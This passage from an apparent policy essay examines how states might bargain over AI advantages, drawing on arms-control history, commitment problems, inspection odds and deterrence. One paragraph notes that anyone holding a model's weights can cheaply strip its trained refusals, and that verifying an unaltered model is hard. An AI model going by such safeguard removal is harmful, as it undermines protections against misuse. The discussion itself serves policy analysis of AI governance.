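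A state can't scrap its knowledge. Chadefaux acknowledges this but replies that knowledge, experience and morale matter mostly in combination with material things. He suggests that power might depend on material resources M and immaterial ones I according to

power = Mᵃ × I^(1 − a),

where a is the weight of material resources. A state can then offset any growth in I by reducing M. If its knowledge becomes four times as good, it has to give up 29% of its material resources when a is 0.8, 75% when a is 0.5, and over 99% when a is 0.2. Chadefaux's reply is therefore persuasive for capabilities that depend heavily on equipment, and much less so for the rest.

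An a of 0.5 treats chips and efficient methods as equally important. A state whose methods became six times as efficient in a year would then have to give up five-sixths of its chips to keep its capability unchanged, which no government is likely to accept. But if its rival learned the same methods, neither would gain on the other, and a fixed ratio of chips could preserve the balance, as the Washington treaty's ratios were meant to do for battleships. In that case, the spread of knowledge makes a bargain easier. The formula doesn't fit a capability that needs very few chips, because giving up data centres would hardly weaken it.

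Chips also earn money, and Chadefaux finds that war becomes possible again when the same asset brings both wealth and power and the two states value the future differently. The rising state may refuse a limit because it would lose wealth or because it would be weaker against a third country. Domestic opposition is another obstacle. After the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, accepted naval limits in 1930, which many on the right considered treason, a would-be assassin shot him.

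The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, is an example of a lasting bargain. France, West Germany and their partners put coal and steel under a common authority, which could monitor production and fine members that broke the rules. As Chadefaux notes, the authority had no force to back its decisions, but monitoring would have given early warning if one country had begun to prepare for war. The arrangement controlled materials for making weapons but did not restrict knowledge of how to make them.

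### Promising not to use the advantage

The leading state could instead promise not to exploit its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals of such a promise. The United States would be far more powerful when the time came to keep its word, so penalties that seem heavy today might then do little to deter it. Its intentions could also change if a new government took office or the chance to dominate proved tempting.

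Spending money now to prove good intentions doesn't solve the problem. If using the advantage would be worth 2.64 to an aggressive leader, that leader would pay 1 today to avoid a preventive war and then break the promise, so the payment wouldn't distinguish an aggressive leader from a sincere one. A deposit that the leader loses only by breaking the promise would work better. If the deposit were 3, an aggressive leader would lose more than they gained by breaking the promise. Patell and Guest discuss placing resources in escrow for this purpose, but they warn that the gains from dominance might outweigh any practical sum. Someone would also have to hold the deposit where a far stronger state couldn't seize it.

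Copying can make the leader's promise of restraint easier to believe. Patell and Guest observe that rivals who expect to catch up need that restraint to last only until they do. If rivals could match the technology within a year, breaking the promise would be worth 0.26 to the leader, so a deposit of 0.3 would be enough. This reasoning fails if the leader could use that year to make its advantage permanent, for example by disarming its rivals.

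The leader might also design its AI systems so that they couldn't, or wouldn't, help it threaten another country's survival. Copying is an obstacle, because anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove the refusals trained into it. The United States would have to show that nobody had altered the model since the inspection. Its rivals would also have to believe that it had no secret system, which might require them to track large amounts of American computing power.

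Patell and Guest think partial measures could still help, because rivals may already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse it. If so, a little reassurance might keep them from attacking.

### What inspectors can confirm

Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival has a secret reactor. If inspectors who would find such a reactor nine times in ten search and find nothing, the chance that it exists falls from 50% to about 9%. If they are looking for a hidden copy of a file, which they would find only one time in ten, a clean search lowers the chance from 50% to about 47%. Agreements that limit chips or buildings can therefore reassure a rival far more than agreements to delete files.

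Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are doubtful about inspecting even the AI systems that a state admits to having. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and run through the whole economy. Inspectors would have to see so much that they would expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware or safety procedures. This would not require deleting any systems, but a state could still leave the markings off a secret one.

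### Making an attack unattractive

Mueller suggests three ways to avert attacks on AI development. A state can protect its own projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals and reward them for restraint.

Copying makes protection easier, since a spare copy of a model costs very little. Mueller adds that most protective measures do not make rivals less secure, because they provide little offensive power. But the state must pay for its defences in advance, and an attacker can choose any weak point that remains. He also counts attacking the rival's forces first as protection, which risks the major war that protection is supposed to prevent. Frelinger and Mueller would combine resilience with new ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces. This could reduce the danger without the need to find or delete copies.

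Threats of retaliation can deter an attack whether or not the rival's knowledge can spread, because they work by making the expected harm to the attacker outweigh the gains. But the threatening state must be able to identify the attacker. Sabotage and cyberattacks are hard to trace, so Mueller considers better ways of identifying attackers clearly desirable. The threat must also be believable. A state can make its threat more convincing by specifying what would trigger it, but its opponent may then feel free to do anything short of that.

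Reassurance may conflict with the other two approaches. A state can't make its AI projects both as secure as possible and vulnerable enough to calm a rival, and sharing technology may strengthen the rival's ability to attack. Mueller also warns that a reputation changes slowly, so a state that has long seemed threatening will struggle to persuade others that it has become harmless.

Unlike most promises, shared knowledge can't be taken back. In Powell's game, the rising state had nothing to hand over on the first day that would close the gap of 0.64 between the declining state's payoffs from war and peace. Designs, methods or model weights might close it, because the declining state would keep them after its rival grew stronger. If sharing them reduced the coming shift in the rival's odds of winning from 0.4 to 0.3, the declining state would no longer have reason to fight. The rising state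 would also do better than in a war, getting 4.32 instead of 2.4.

Sharing knowledge would work only if the declining state could use it, and that state might lack the necessary chips or skilled staff. The companies that own much of the knowledge might also refuse to give it away. Sharing would be reckless if a single user could cause a catastrophe with the capability, because the giver couldn't take it back.
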